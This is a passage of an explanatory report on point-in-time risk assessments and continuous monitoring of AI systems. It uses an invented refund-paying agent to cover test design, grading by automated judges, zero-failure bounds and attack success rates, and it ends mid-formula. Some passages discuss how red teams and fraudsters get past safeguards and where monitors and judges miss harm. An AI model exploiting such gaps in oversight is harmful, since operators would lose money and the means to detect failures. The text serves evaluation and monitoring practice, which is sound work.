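# Point-in-time risk assessments and continuous monitoring of AI systems

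## What are a point-in-time risk assessment and continuous monitoring?

A point-in-time risk assessment, or snapshot, is a judgement about one stated risk of one AI system. Assessors base it on evidence gathered up to a given date about a particular version of the system. Continuous monitoring is repeated or ongoing measurement of a system while people are using it. The assessment usually comes first, because somebody has to decide whether to release the system before there is any use to measure. Monitoring then helps the operator check whether that judgement still holds.

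Most of the vocabulary comes from safety engineering, computer security and auditing. An example helps distinguish the terms. Suppose a retailer hands its customer service to an AI agent, a system that takes actions as well as producing text. The agent reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and can pay refunds of up to $200 without staff approval. The retailer worries that the agent will pay refunds to customers who are not entitled to them.

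### Hazards, tests, assessments and decisions

Safety engineers use "risk" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech, where it means anything that might go wrong. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) defines a hazard as a condition that can lead a system to cause harm, and ties risk to both the probability that the hazard becomes reality and the severity if it does. In the invented example, the hazard is the agent's ability to send money based on a customer's story. To state the risk, the retailer also needs to know how often the agent pays wrongly and how much each mistake costs.

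The first quantity, the failure rate, is the share of uses in which the harmful behaviour occurs. Risk also depends on how much harm each failure causes. If 1,000 customers a day ask the invented agent for a refund and it wrongly pays 1% of them, a refund limit of $200 means the retailer loses up to $2,000 a day. With a limit of $5, the same failure rate would cost it no more than $50 a day.

A test result is much narrower than a risk. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2008, describes testing as exercising something under specified conditions and comparing its actual behaviour with the expected behaviour. For the refund agent, a tester might play a customer who claims a parcel never arrived, although the courier has a signature for it. The agent should refuse the refund, and the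 tester records whether it refuses or pays. A file of such runs, with their inputs, outputs, settings, grades and dates, is test execution data.

The same NIST guide lists two assessment methods besides testing: examining documents and logs, and interviewing people. It warns that testing often has a narrow scope because testers run out of time, while attackers can take as long as they need. Someone assessing the invented agent would probably also read its written instructions and ask the staff how they handle disputed refunds.

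Whether to deploy is also a separate question, and often a different person answers it. US federal agencies explicitly separate this decision from the assessment. *Continuous Monitoring of Information Security* (Radack, 2011) lists "Assess", "Authorize" and "Monitor" as distinct steps in the Risk Management Framework, NIST's procedure for government information systems. In the "Authorize" step, according to *Supplemental Guidance on Ongoing Authorization* (Dempsey, Ross and Stine, 2014), a senior official reviews the evidence, determines whether the risk of running the system is acceptable and, if it is, explicitly accepts it. Two retailers could both read the same assessment of the invented agent correctly and still decide differently, perhaps because one of them already loses $2,000 a day to mistakes by human staff.

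### What a snapshot covers

A snapshot of the invented agent might read: "On 3 March, version 4.2, with a refund limit of $200, wrongly paid 10 of 1,000 scripted refund requests. At current volumes we expect wrongful refunds to cost at most $2,000 a day." A full record would have more fields, but this one specifies the risk, the version, the date and the tests. It doesn't cover other risks, such as whether the agent leaks customers' addresses. It also doesn't cover how version 4.3 behaves, or how the agent responds to customers who use tricks the script's author didn't think of.

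The assessment also contains no evidence about 4 March. Anyone who relies on it then assumes that nothing relevant has changed since it was done, which is usually safe on 4 March but much less so by September. Dempsey, Chawla and colleagues (2011), in *Information Security Continuous Monitoring (ISCM) for Federal Information Systems and Organizations*, make the same point about government computers. They write that the first permission to operate rests on evidence from one point in time, "but systems and environments of operation change". Assessors can make the assumption explicit by stating a validity period, during which people may still rely on the assessment, and by naming triggers, which are events that require somebody to review or repeat it.

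The word "version" is ambiguous because it could refer to the model or to the whole system that customers use. A model is the trained network that turns an input into an output. A configured system is the model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data sources, memory and safeguards. The model inside the invented refund agent could also be used in a homework helper, where it would have no means of sending anyone money. The retailer can also change the risk without changing the model, for example by raising the refund limit to $2,000 or rewriting the instruction about lost parcels.

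Benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions developers use to compare models, miss much of this. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers often embed models in larger systems and workflows, which creates cases that benchmarks do not currently measure. Auditors had taken the wider view of ordinary software long before. *Expanding Service Organization Controls Reporting* (Journal of Accountancy, 2011) explains that they count people, procedures and data as parts of a system, along with hardware and programs.

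An AI system can respond differently to two identical requests even when nobody has changed the system or its configuration. Rao and colleagues describe AI outputs as typically non-deterministic, with differences that range from subtle to vast. In language models, the main cause is deliberate random sampling. The model computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software around it usually picks one at random, in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Suppose the hypothetical agent reaches the point in a reply where it must approve or decline a refund, and it gives a 1% probability to the words that approve it and 99% to the words that decline it. In about one run in a hundred, the agent will approve the refund and the payment will go out.

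Operators can set the software to always choose the most probable token. This removes most of the variation, but not reliably all of it, because tiny rounding differences in the hardware's arithmetic can change which token ranks first when two are almost equally probable. An agent's behavior can also vary because the databases and web pages it consults may return something different the second time. Passing a test once therefore shows only that a system can behave well on that input. To learn how often it does, a tester has to repeat the run and count the passes.

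### From a single test to live measurement

Rao and colleagues wrote NIST AI 800-4 (March 2026) after three workshops with practitioners and a review of 87 papers. They define post-deployment monitoring broadly. The post-deployment period begins once a system is in "at least partial working operation", so a pilot with a few hundred customers counts. Monitoring is any type of measurement, "potentially 'continuous'", and their examples include tracking, evaluation and data collection. They limit the term to the system and the components that interact with it directly, which excludes things like economic trends and adoption rates.

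They sort monitoring within that boundary into six categories according to what it measures: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure keeps the service running, how the system interacts with people, how well it withstands attack and misuse, whether it complies with rules, and what large-scale effects it has. Wrongful refunds by the invented agent would belong to the first category, or to the fourth if fraudsters were causing them.

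By this definition, a single test that somebody reruns a month after launch is monitoring. "Continuous monitoring" is a narrower term because the measurement has to recur. In the 2011 guide to federal systems, Dempsey and colleagues explain in a footnote that "continuous" means often enough to support decisions about risk, and that data collection, "no matter how frequent", happens at discrete intervals. No fixed sampling rate therefore makes monitoring continuous; the next measurement has to arrive in time to change what somebody does. A weekly check might be enough for the invented retailer while refunds are limited to $200, but it would be far too infrequent if the limit were $20,000.

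Between one test and the measurement of every use lies a range of arrangements, which the table illustrates with the invented agent.

| Form | What starts it | Who supplies the inputs | Invented refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single test | A tester's question | Tester | One scripted claim about a lost parcel |
| Snapshot | A decision that somebody has to make | Tester | 1,000 scripted requests before launch |
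| Scheduled retest | The calendar | Tester | The same requests on the first of each month |
| Triggered retest | An event named in advance | Tester | The same requests after the supplier updates the model |
| Sampled review | The calendar, or a fixed share of traffic | Real customers | Staff check 200 of last week's refunds |
| Live measurement | Each use | Real customers | Software checks every refund as the agent pays it |

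How often a system is checked and where the inputs come from are separate choices. The retailer could run its scripted requests every hour and learn almost at once that an update had broken something, yet never notice a new trick that customers were sharing on a forum. A weekly review of real refunds could catch the trick, but up to a week late. The author of a scripted request knows the right answer beforehand, but with a real customer the retailer has to find out whether the parcel arrived. Until it does, it has no ground truth label, the trusted judgement of whether a given output was right or harmful. Live measurement therefore provides a different kind of evidence from a snapshot, and it would be a mistake to treat it as more of the same.

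US federal agencies assess security both on a schedule and in response to events. The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 required agencies to assess their security controls (the safeguards on a system) as often as the risk called for and at least once a year. The 2011 guide mentions annual, quarterly, monthly and daily checks, and it allows sampling because it is impractical for an organisation to assess every aspect of every control at all times. When an event requires a new decision, the 2014 guidance from Dempsey and colleagues lets the responsible official choose between a complete review and one limited to what changed.

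No one has settled how often AI systems need to be monitored. NIST's *New Report*, the announcement that accompanied AI 800-4, lists this among its open questions, along with how monitoring relates to auditing.

### Precedents in security and auditing

The distinction between a one-time check and a continuing one is much older than language models. A familiar example of a one-time check is the penetration test, in which a company hires specialists to try to break into its systems. *CHECK penetration testing*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, defines this as a way of gaining assurance by attempting to breach a system's security with an adversary's tools and techniques, and compares it to a health check at the doctor's. The comparison also illustrates a limit of one-time checks, since a normal blood pressure reading in January is weak evidence about December. *CRV2 CantHackSecure*,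 a page from the archived wiki of the software security foundation OWASP, calls penetration testing "generally a point in time test" whose findings lose value as the source code changes.

Accountants make this distinction in their reports. Firms that process other companies' data, such as payroll processors and cloud providers, can hire an independent accountant to produce a SOC 2 report on their controls. According to the Journal of Accountancy, a type 1 report contains the accountant's opinion on whether the firm has described its system fairly and designed its controls suitably. A type 2 report adds an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively, along with the accountant's tests and their results.

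The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, calls the type 1 report a snapshot. In its example, the auditor picks one former employee and confirms that the firm revoked that person's access. A type 2 report has to support the larger claim that the controls worked "throughout the specified period" (*Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations*, 2022). That period usually lasts three to twelve months, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What Should the Scope Period Be for My SOC 2 Type 2*.

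A type 1 opinion covers the design of controls on one date, while a type 2 opinion covers both their design and their operation over a period. A sound rule that employees ignore could therefore satisfy a type 1 auditor. A type 2 report still covers only the past, so a customer who reads in July about the months from January to June has no evidence about July. Some controls also never have to operate during the period. The Cloud Security Alliance says that auditors do not count this as an exception, but that it can raise questions. Similarly, a quarter in which no fraudster approached the invented refund agent would provide little evidence of how it handles fraud.

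The US government took the idea of continuing assessment furthest. Its agencies had used a process called certification and accreditation, and a commentary at Federal News Network described NIST's revised risk management guide as a shift from that "point in time" approach to continual assessment. The 2011 guide then named the new approach information security continuous monitoring and defined it as maintaining awareness of security, vulnerabilities and threats to inform decisions about risk. Three years later, the supplementary guidance explained how a system could move from "static, point-in-time" authorization to ongoing, near real-time authorization.

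The guidance allowed the move only if the system had passed a complete initial review and a monitoring programme covering every implemented control was already running. Monitoring therefore started from a point-in-time assessment, and the responsible official could still order a new one if an event pushed the risk above the organisation's agreed tolerance. NIST later incorporated this guidance into the second revision of its main framework document.

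These precedents carry over to AI only in part. Many of the checks in a security programme have definite answers, such as whether a server has the latest patch or whether a former employee can still log in. Whether the invented agent should have paid a particular refund is often a matter of judgement. Khlaaf adds that security protects a system from its surroundings, while safety protects the surroundings from the system. A penetration tester would look for ways to trick the agent into paying, and could easily miss that it also overpays honest customers whom it has misunderstood. Software teams also monitor their systems as part of the practice known as DevOps, and the industry later extended this monitoring to traditional machine learning. Rao and colleagues believe those tools supply only a small part of the measurement that more advanced AI systems need.

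## What does a test-backed risk assessment contain, and how is it made?

Assessors begin by stating a risk and finish by storing a record, and a mistake at any step in between can make the final number meaningless. Suppose the retailer rewrites the invented refund agent's instructions after version 4.2 wrongly paid 10 of 1,000 scripted requests. It then assesses the new version, 4.3, which makes no wrongful payments in 1,000 runs. How much the retailer can rely on this result depends on how it set up, ran and graded the test.

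### The risk and the limit

The risk has to be specific enough for a test to show whether it happened. The retailer tests whether the agent pays refunds to customers who are not entitled to them. "The agent mishandles refunds" would be too vague, because graders might disagree about whether to count customers who were wrongly refused a refund. The assessors also need a unit to count. The retailer counts requests that should be refused under its policy, so its failure rate is the share of those requests that the agent pays.

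The retailer then sets a limit of $1,000 a day in wrongful refunds. With 1,000 requests a day and a maximum refund of $200, that allows five wrongful refunds a day at the maximum amount, or 0.5% of requests. This assumes the agent should refuse every request. Many customers will be honest, so the real loss at that failure rate would be smaller.

The retailer should write the limit down before anyone sees a result. A team that already knows its agent failed in 0.8% of runs will find reasons to set the limit at 1%, and then no test result could have stopped the release. Under *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for assessing whole AI systems, assessors may call a claim about a rate supported only if they fixed the highest tolerable rate before the test and the upper confidence bound of the result does not exceed it. That bound is roughly the highest true failure rate that is still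 plausible given the results.

### The system and its operating conditions

The retailer then records the system's configuration and keeps it fixed during testing. This includes the model build, sampling settings, instructions, order-lookup and refund tools, databases and $200 cap. If the supplier changed the model halfway through the 1,000 runs, the combined result would not accurately describe either version.

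Testers can also start with a version that differs from the one users will get. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, compare the versions that a developer might give to red teamers, people who try to make a system misbehave. A snapshot without safety measures does not represent the safety of the finished product. Even a pre-release build with safeguards may lack the policy enforcement and misuse detection used in production. Testers can examine the full production system only after it has been released to users.

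Test results depend on the test conditions as well as the components tested. The invented retailer tests its agent in English, by text chat, against a copy of its order database so that no real money moves. The copy always responds within a second, so if the live database sometimes times out, the tests don't show what the agent does when it cannot find an order.

### Writing the cases and running them

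For version 4.3 the assessors write 200 new requests. They can't rely on the old script, because a developer who has read its ten failures could fix those ten without fixing the underlying fault. In the new requests, customers falsely report lost parcels, return goods after the deadline, claim twice for one order or pretend to be a manager. The difficulty of the requests affects the result, because almost any agent would have a low failure rate on 200 clumsy lies.

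Test cases can contain mistakes too. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examined the airline part of τ-bench, a public test in which agents serve simulated customers. Errors and ambiguities in the tasks had caused the test to understate by nearly 50% how often leading models succeeded on all five attempts at a task. In such tests, another language model usually plays the customer, and it can stray from its script. A simulated customer who gives up after one refusal also tests the agent much less than one who argues.

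Because the agent's replies vary, the retailer runs each case five times, for a total of 1,000 runs. If the agent wrongly pays a certain refund request one time in five, a single run would miss the problem 80% of the time, while five runs would miss it only about a third of the time. Testers have to restore the database after every run, because an early refund could change how the agent treats the same order later. The cases still need to be varied, since running one request five times reveals less about how the agent handles other requests than running five different requests would.

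### Grading the outputs

The simplest grader for this agent is a software rule that checks after each run whether the payment log shows a refund. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes a similar rule in τ-bench, which compares the final state of the database with the correct one. Rules can have bugs. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites OSWorld, a test of computer use, where broken grading code understated performance on tasks in the Chrome browser by 28%.

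Even a scoring rule without bugs can give an agent credit for doing nothing. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), an agent that stopped immediately passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench. When the right response is to deny a refund, an idle agent leaves the database in the correct state. The right response is a denial in all 200 of the retailer's cases, so an agent with a broken refund tool would score 1,000 out of 1,000. The retailer therefore adds 50 requests from customers who are entitled to their money. The invented agent pays 48 of them, so a broken refund tool does not explain its results on the original cases.

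The final state also doesn't show how the agent reached it. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, warn that an agent can reach a correct answer by an incorrect path, and that the answer alone does not show whether the agent will be right again. The refund agent might refuse a claim about a lost parcel because it found the courier's signature, or because the order lookup crashed. A log of its tool calls would show which happened. Kirgis and colleagues recommend logging the grader's input, instructions and decision as well, so that somebody can check the grading later.

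Some failures don't appear in the payment log. If the agent promises a refund in writing and a clerk honours it the next day, the log for that run is empty. To catch such failures, testers often give the transcripts to an automated judge, a language model that labels each one as acceptable or harmful. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) compared one judge's labels with those of human experts on 270 responses. The judge missed harm in 26 responses and wrongly flagged 10 as harmful. The paper reports a false negative rate of 9.6%, but this figure divides the misses by all 270 responses. The judge missed about 13% of the responses that the experts considered harmful.

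In *SARSteer* (2025), people and another judge labelled the same 500 responses, and this judge erred the other way, flagging 43 safe ones and missing only 3 unsafe ones. Assessors therefore have to compare their own judge with human labels, on the kind of material they are testing, to learn which way it errs. Refunds may be hard to judge, since Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found language models unreliable at spotting safety problems in advice on regulated subjects such as finance, and better at recognising overt harm such as violence.

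A judge can have these weak spots despite a good average. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) compared several judges with reference labels across categories of harm, using both plain and reworded questions. Rewording increased disagreement with the labels in 45 of 49 combinations of judge and category. Uneven accuracy matters most when a judge reports no failures. A judge that missed 13% of wrongful payments at random would almost never miss all of five failures, but one that did not recognise store credit as a refund could. The retailer can look for such blind spots by giving the grader the ten transcripts in which version 4.2 paid wrongly and checking whether it flags every one.

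### From a failure rate to a verdict

The invented agent failed in none of its 1,000 runs. If each run is an independent trial, the upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 0.3%. Runs that crashed before the agent made a decision don't belong in the total, because counting them as passes would make the result look stronger than it is.

To turn a failure rate into money, R-BED uses a formula for the expected loss per use of a configured system:

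E[L | A] = P(F | A) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H, F, A]

Here A is the configured system, F a failure, H harm that results from the failure after the safeguards have acted, and S the severity of that harm. The expected loss is the probability of failure, times the probability that a failure causes harm, times the average severity of that harm. For the refund agent, the retailer enters a 0.3% probability of failure, a probability of 1 that a failure causes harm, and an average severity of $200. The expected loss is therefore $0.60 per request, or $600 a day. This is an upper estimate because all three inputs are upper estimates.

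Safeguards mostly act on the second factor, the chance that a failure causes harm. Srivastava illustrates this with made-up figures for an agent that fails in 4% of sessions. If 80% of failures cause harm, with an average severity of 60, the expected loss is 1.92 per session. With an independent limit check, only 1% of failures cause harm and the expected loss falls to 0.028, even though the agent fails as often as before and the remaining harms are slightly more severe on average.

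An assessor can easily credit a safeguard with an effect that nobody has tested. Suppose the retailer's staff review each day's refunds before the bank sends the money overnight, and a manager believes they would catch half of the wrongful ones. The 1,000 runs provide no evidence for that, because the agent never failed and the staff had nothing to catch. Srivastava proposes forcing the failure to see what the safeguard does. The retailer's testers bypass the agent and send 100 refunds above $200 straight to the payment service, which rejects them all. That supports the figure of $200. Nobody has tested the staff review in this way, so the second factor stays at 1.

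A severe loss is also possible even when the average loss is low. If a fraudster found a trick that worked every time and shared it widely, 1,000 requests could cost the retailer $200,000 in a day. Srivastava asks for a separate estimate of this "stressed loss", the loss in a severe but plausible scenario, and does not require a probability for it.

The verdict comes from comparing the result with the limit. Version 4.3 passes because 0.3% is below 0.5%. R-BED would label the claim "Supported (bounded)", meaning it holds only for the tested version, conditions and period. If the upper bound had been 0.7%, the label would have been "Unresolved", which Srivastava refuses to treat as safe. The decision to deploy is a separate step, as in the US federal procedure. R-BED also keeps the test result separate from the judgement of the evidence.

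The invented retailer's finished record might look like this.

| Field | Entry for the invented refund agent |
|---|---|
| Risk | The agent pays a refund to which the customer is not entitled |
| Limit, set on 10 March | 0.5% of requests that policy says to refuse; $1,000 a day |
| Configured system | Version 4.3, with model build, settings, instructions, tools and $200 cap listed |
| Conditions | English text chat; copy of the order database |
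| Tests, 16–17 March | 200 new cases, five runs each |
| Grading | Payment-log rule on every run; judge for written promises, checked on ten known failures |
| Result | 0 failures in 1,000 runs; upper bound about 0.3% |
| Check for idleness | Paid 48 of 50 legitimate requests |
| Severity and safeguards | At most $200 per refund; cap held in 100 forced attempts; staff review untested |
| Verdict | Within the limit; expected loss at most $600 a day |
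| Not covered | Other languages, database outages, a trick that spreads |
| Review | 17 June, or sooner if the system changes |

The retailer would store the 1,000 transcripts with this summary. Without them, nobody could regrade the runs after discovering a fault in the grader.

### Three published designs

The refund agent is easy to assess because testers can watch it fail as often as they like. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) addresses harms that nobody can reproduce in a test, such as the collapse of a power grid. It adapts a method from nuclear power and aerospace, where engineers estimate the chance of a rare accident by breaking it into steps.

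Assessors work through a catalogue of the system's capabilities, knowledge and access to the outside world, and of the parts of society it could harm. For each entry, they write scenarios as causal chains and estimate the likelihood of every link. For a simple chain, they multiply the probabilities that a capability exists, that someone misuses it and that the misuse causes harm. Severity runs from level 1, marginal, to level 6, globally catastrophic. Likelihood runs from level 8, which covers odds between 1:1 and 1:10, down to level 0, for events less likely than one in a trillion. A fixed table converts each pair of severity and likelihood levels into a risk level from 0 to 9.

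The resulting report card shows the highest risk level in each group of scenarios, because an average would understate the worst one. It also lists the system, version, date, team and assumptions, and a timestamped log records the reasoning. Test results are only one input. If red teamers got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, Wisakanto and colleagues would treat that as partial evidence for one link in one chain. The rest of the assessment is largely expert judgement, and they acknowledge that another team might not reach exactly the same risk levels.

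R-BED has the narrower purpose of deciding whether one configured system may operate, and it attaches an expiry date to the evidence. Its rules are strict when evidence is thin. In the paper's example, which uses a fictional refund agent unrelated to the one in this report, a safeguard stops all 25 forced over-limit refunds. The upper bound on the failure rate is still 13.7%, above the 10% limit set beforehand, so the claim remains unresolved. After 60 more attempts in a retest, again with none getting through, the bound falls to 6% and the claim becomes supported.

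*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers the last step, recording the results. It presents a system that collects published test results and shows whether someone could rerun each test, how complete its documentation is, who reported the score, and whether the score is comparable with others. The system gives no pass or fail verdict and does not estimate risk. The paper applies it to about 102,000 results from 5,816 models. Of roughly 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed for a rerun, such as the sampling temperature or the maximum output length. When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the system's 5% threshold about half the time. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the threshold ignores sampling variation, but readers can't tell without the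 settings.

There is no evidence yet that any of these designs leads to safer decisions. Wisakanto and colleagues consulted risk experts while developing their framework, but their spreadsheet tool was an alpha version in initial user testing. Srivastava says that no component of R-BED has been empirically validated and lists seven hypotheses for others to test. The existing software checks show only that the code follows the specification. Evaluation Cards is furthest along in practice because it already runs on real data. Interviewees liked it, but a systematic study of its usability is still to come.

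### Why a pass rate on attacks is not a probability of harm

Commercial red-teaming software produces a report that looks much simpler. Confident AI's *Risk Profiles* lists every attack with its input, the system's output, the type of vulnerability and the attack method, and marks it passed, failed or errored. It adds a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a security industry standard, and exports a PDF for managers and compliance staff. That standard measures how easily an attacker could exploit a flaw and how the attack would affect a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability, but not how much money the retailer would lose.

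The usual headline figure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieved their goal. Snyk's *How We Evaluate Model Risk* calls such rates "our empirical stand-in for likelihood". Dreadnode, another vendor, combines the rate with the attack's severity and effect into a single risk score. These numbers are useful for finding weaknesses and deciding which to fix first, but they do not measure likelihood itself.

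Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain that an attack success rate depends on which harmful goals the testers choose, how they attack, who judges success and how they add up the attempts. The method of adding up can greatly change the rate. Suppose a trick makes the refund agent pay in 1% of attempts. A tester who counts single attempts reports 1%, while one who allows 100 independent attempts at each goal, and counts the goal as achieved if any attempt works, reports 63%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), using 6,442 human-verified samples, also found that automated judges significantly overestimate how often attacks succeed.

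An attack success rate, however accurate, doesn't show how often people attack. R-BED calculates the loss from misuse by multiplying the probability of an attempt by the probability that it succeeds and by the severity, and a red-team test measures only the probability of success. If 2 of the retailer's 1,000 daily customers try a trick that works 30% of the time, the agent will make about four wrongful payments a week. If the trick spreads and 200 customers try it each day, the agent will make about 420 a week, although the attack success rate is the same. Srivastava adds that the number of attempts depends partly on the system, because attackers respond to its defences.

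## How much can a finite set of tests show, even if nothing changes?

The hypothetical retailer's case for version 4.3 rests on one number, the 0.3% upper bound on the agent's failure rate after 1,000 runs without a failure. Even if the agent and its customers stayed exactly the same for ten years, the test still couldn't rule out a failure rate of up to 0.3%. Changes after deployment are an additional problem.

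### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the agent wrongly pays a share p of the requests it should refuse. It then handles one request correctly with probability 1 − p, and n independent requests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalising the bound in 1983. For 1,000 clean runs, the bound is 0.299%. If the invented shop's agent grew to handle 50,000 refund conversations a month, a failure rate at that bound would mean about 150 wrongful payments a month, again assuming that the agent should refuse every request.

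The bound is not an estimate of the failure rate, which could be zero. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) criticises a rule that allowed an AI agent to act without human approval only after ten clean approvals. Ten clean runs cannot rule out a failure rate of 26%.

The number of runs needed grows quickly as the tolerable rate falls.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Failures at that rate in 50,000 conversations a month |
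|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 500 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 250 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 50 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 5 |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million | One every 20 months |

A single failure increases the number of runs a test needs. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control software trained by trial and error, calculates how many runs it takes to show with 90% confidence that a failure rate is below 5%. The answer is 45 runs if none fail, 77 if one fails and 105 if two fail.

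Kaur asks how much a clean test result should change someone's mind. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model misbehaves on none of them, the result favours a misbehaviour rate of 0.5% on such prompts over a rate of 1% by about 14 to 1. It favours 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.3 to 1, which is hardly evidence at all. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are large enough to test for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

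This arithmetic assumes that the runs are independent, that testers drew the inputs from real use, and that the grader labelled every run correctly. The retailer's test meets none of these assumptions.

### Related cases and repeated tries

The retailer wrote 200 cases and ran each one five times. If the agent treats a given case the same way every time, the retailer has 200 independent results instead of 1,000. The upper bound is then 1.5%, or about 740 wrongful payments a month. That is three times the retailer's limit of 0.5%, so the assessment passed only because it counted the repeats as independent results.

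The truth probably lies somewhere between. Survey statisticians roughly correct for clustered data by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per case and ρ is the correlation between them (0 if repeats are independent, 1 if they always agree). If ρ is only 0.2, the 1,000 runs count as about 556 independent runs and the bound is 0.54%, still over the limit. The retailer also can't estimate ρ from this test, because a test with no failures can't show whether failures cluster. Running 598 different cases once each would have been better.

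*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides data on what happens when test questions are repeated. The benchmark has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times.

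The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would make no mistakes on a family of four questions, with four tries at each. The same five models averaged 85.8% on that measure. Small gaps between models also became large ones. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points on whole families.

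The results for GPT-6.2 Astra show how little repeating a question can add. The model scored 97.8% on single tries and got all four tries at a question right 97.5% of the time, compared with about 91% if its errors were scattered at random. It usually got a question right every time or wrong every time. Other models were less consistent. Averaged across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on whole families came from questions that a model never got right, and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

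Variants were much more informative. A model that failed one question was only slightly more likely than chance to fail the others in the same family. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 wrong answers. The other three questions together accounted for 11. For the invented agent, this suggests that refusing one story about a lost parcel is weak evidence that it would refuse the same story with a detail changed.

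However, the benchmark's failure rates don't apply to ordinary use. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed, and they tested models without tools, in a single exchange.

Evaluators can at least say which population they are measuring. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The retailer's 1,000 runs are good evidence about its 200 cases, but the retailer wants to know about requests it didn't write. The uncertainty about those requests is larger because another author might have chosen harder cases.

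The report recommends considering a generalized linear mixed model, which assumes that each answer depends on both the AI system's ability and the question's difficulty. It also treats the questions as a sample from a larger population. When Keller and colleagues applied this method to 22 language models on three public benchmarks, its estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simple averaging, but with narrower ranges of uncertainty. The method requires more assumptions than averaging, and evaluators have to check them.

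The method also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. In an example from NIST, the tested models averaged about 83% on each of two tasks. A model tended to get a given word problem about a small table consistently right or consistently wrong, but its performance on a single question varied more when the task was to judge whether an argument was logically valid. The average doesn't show this difference, yet an operator might want to fix particular cases for the first task and add a second check to every answer for the second.

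### Artificial inputs, attackers and grading errors

The zero-failure bound applies to the population the test cases came from. In the retailer's test, that population is the requests the test's author would write, which may be quite unlike the requests customers send. Honest confusion, half-finished messages and disputes about two orders at once are common in customer service but easy to leave out of a script.

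Attackers violate the assumption more completely. If one wording in a million makes the invented agent pay, testers trying wordings at random would need about three million runs for a 95% chance of finding one. A fraudster who found one could use it in every request. The agent would then fail on 100% of the fraudster's requests, whatever bound the tests had put on its average failure rate across ordinary requests.

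A skilled red team can provide better evidence than a long list of fixed prompts, as Kaur shows with made-up figures. If a team would break an unsafe system 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, a failed campaign is nine times as likely when the system is safe as when it is unsafe. A fixed set of prompts aimed at a harm rate of 0.1% would need about 4,400 clean answers to provide equally strong evidence. If the team would break safe and unsafe systems equally often, its failure would provide no evidence about safety, however high its usual success rate.

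AI developers often publish results of zero that can't be used in the formula. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results from several companies. An OpenAI result came from repeated runs of one task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 tries at each, and in a report on Google's Gemini, a challenge counted as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts worked. Some claims gave a percentage without the number of runs. A "0%" published without counts might also have been rounded down from, for example, 0.4%, which is four failures in 1,000.

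Grading errors also loosen the bound. If a grader catches only a share s of failures, a clean result is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3/(n × s). The retailer's 0.3% bound rises to 0.34% if the judge misses 13% of failures at random, and to 0.6%, above the limit, if it misses half. This correction doesn't cover systematic blind spots, such as the one about store credit. Kaur points out that the scoring rule also defines what counts as a failure. A stricter rule that counts borderline answers will record more failures, so a test of practical size may give a useful result.

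### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Few operators can run three million tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Anthropic, describes a way to learn from tests in which nothing has gone wrong yet. The method relies on the fact that a model's answers vary from run to run. A request that the invented agent refused five times out of five might still have a 1% chance of getting paid. The paper calls this chance the request's elicitation probability. A single run gives only a pass or a fail, but testers can estimate the probability for each request, compare requests that have all passed, and see how close the worst ones are to failing.

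To make a forecast, they estimate the elicitation probability p of every query in a test set and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. They keep the ten highest scores and fit a straight line,

log(1/n) = aψ + b

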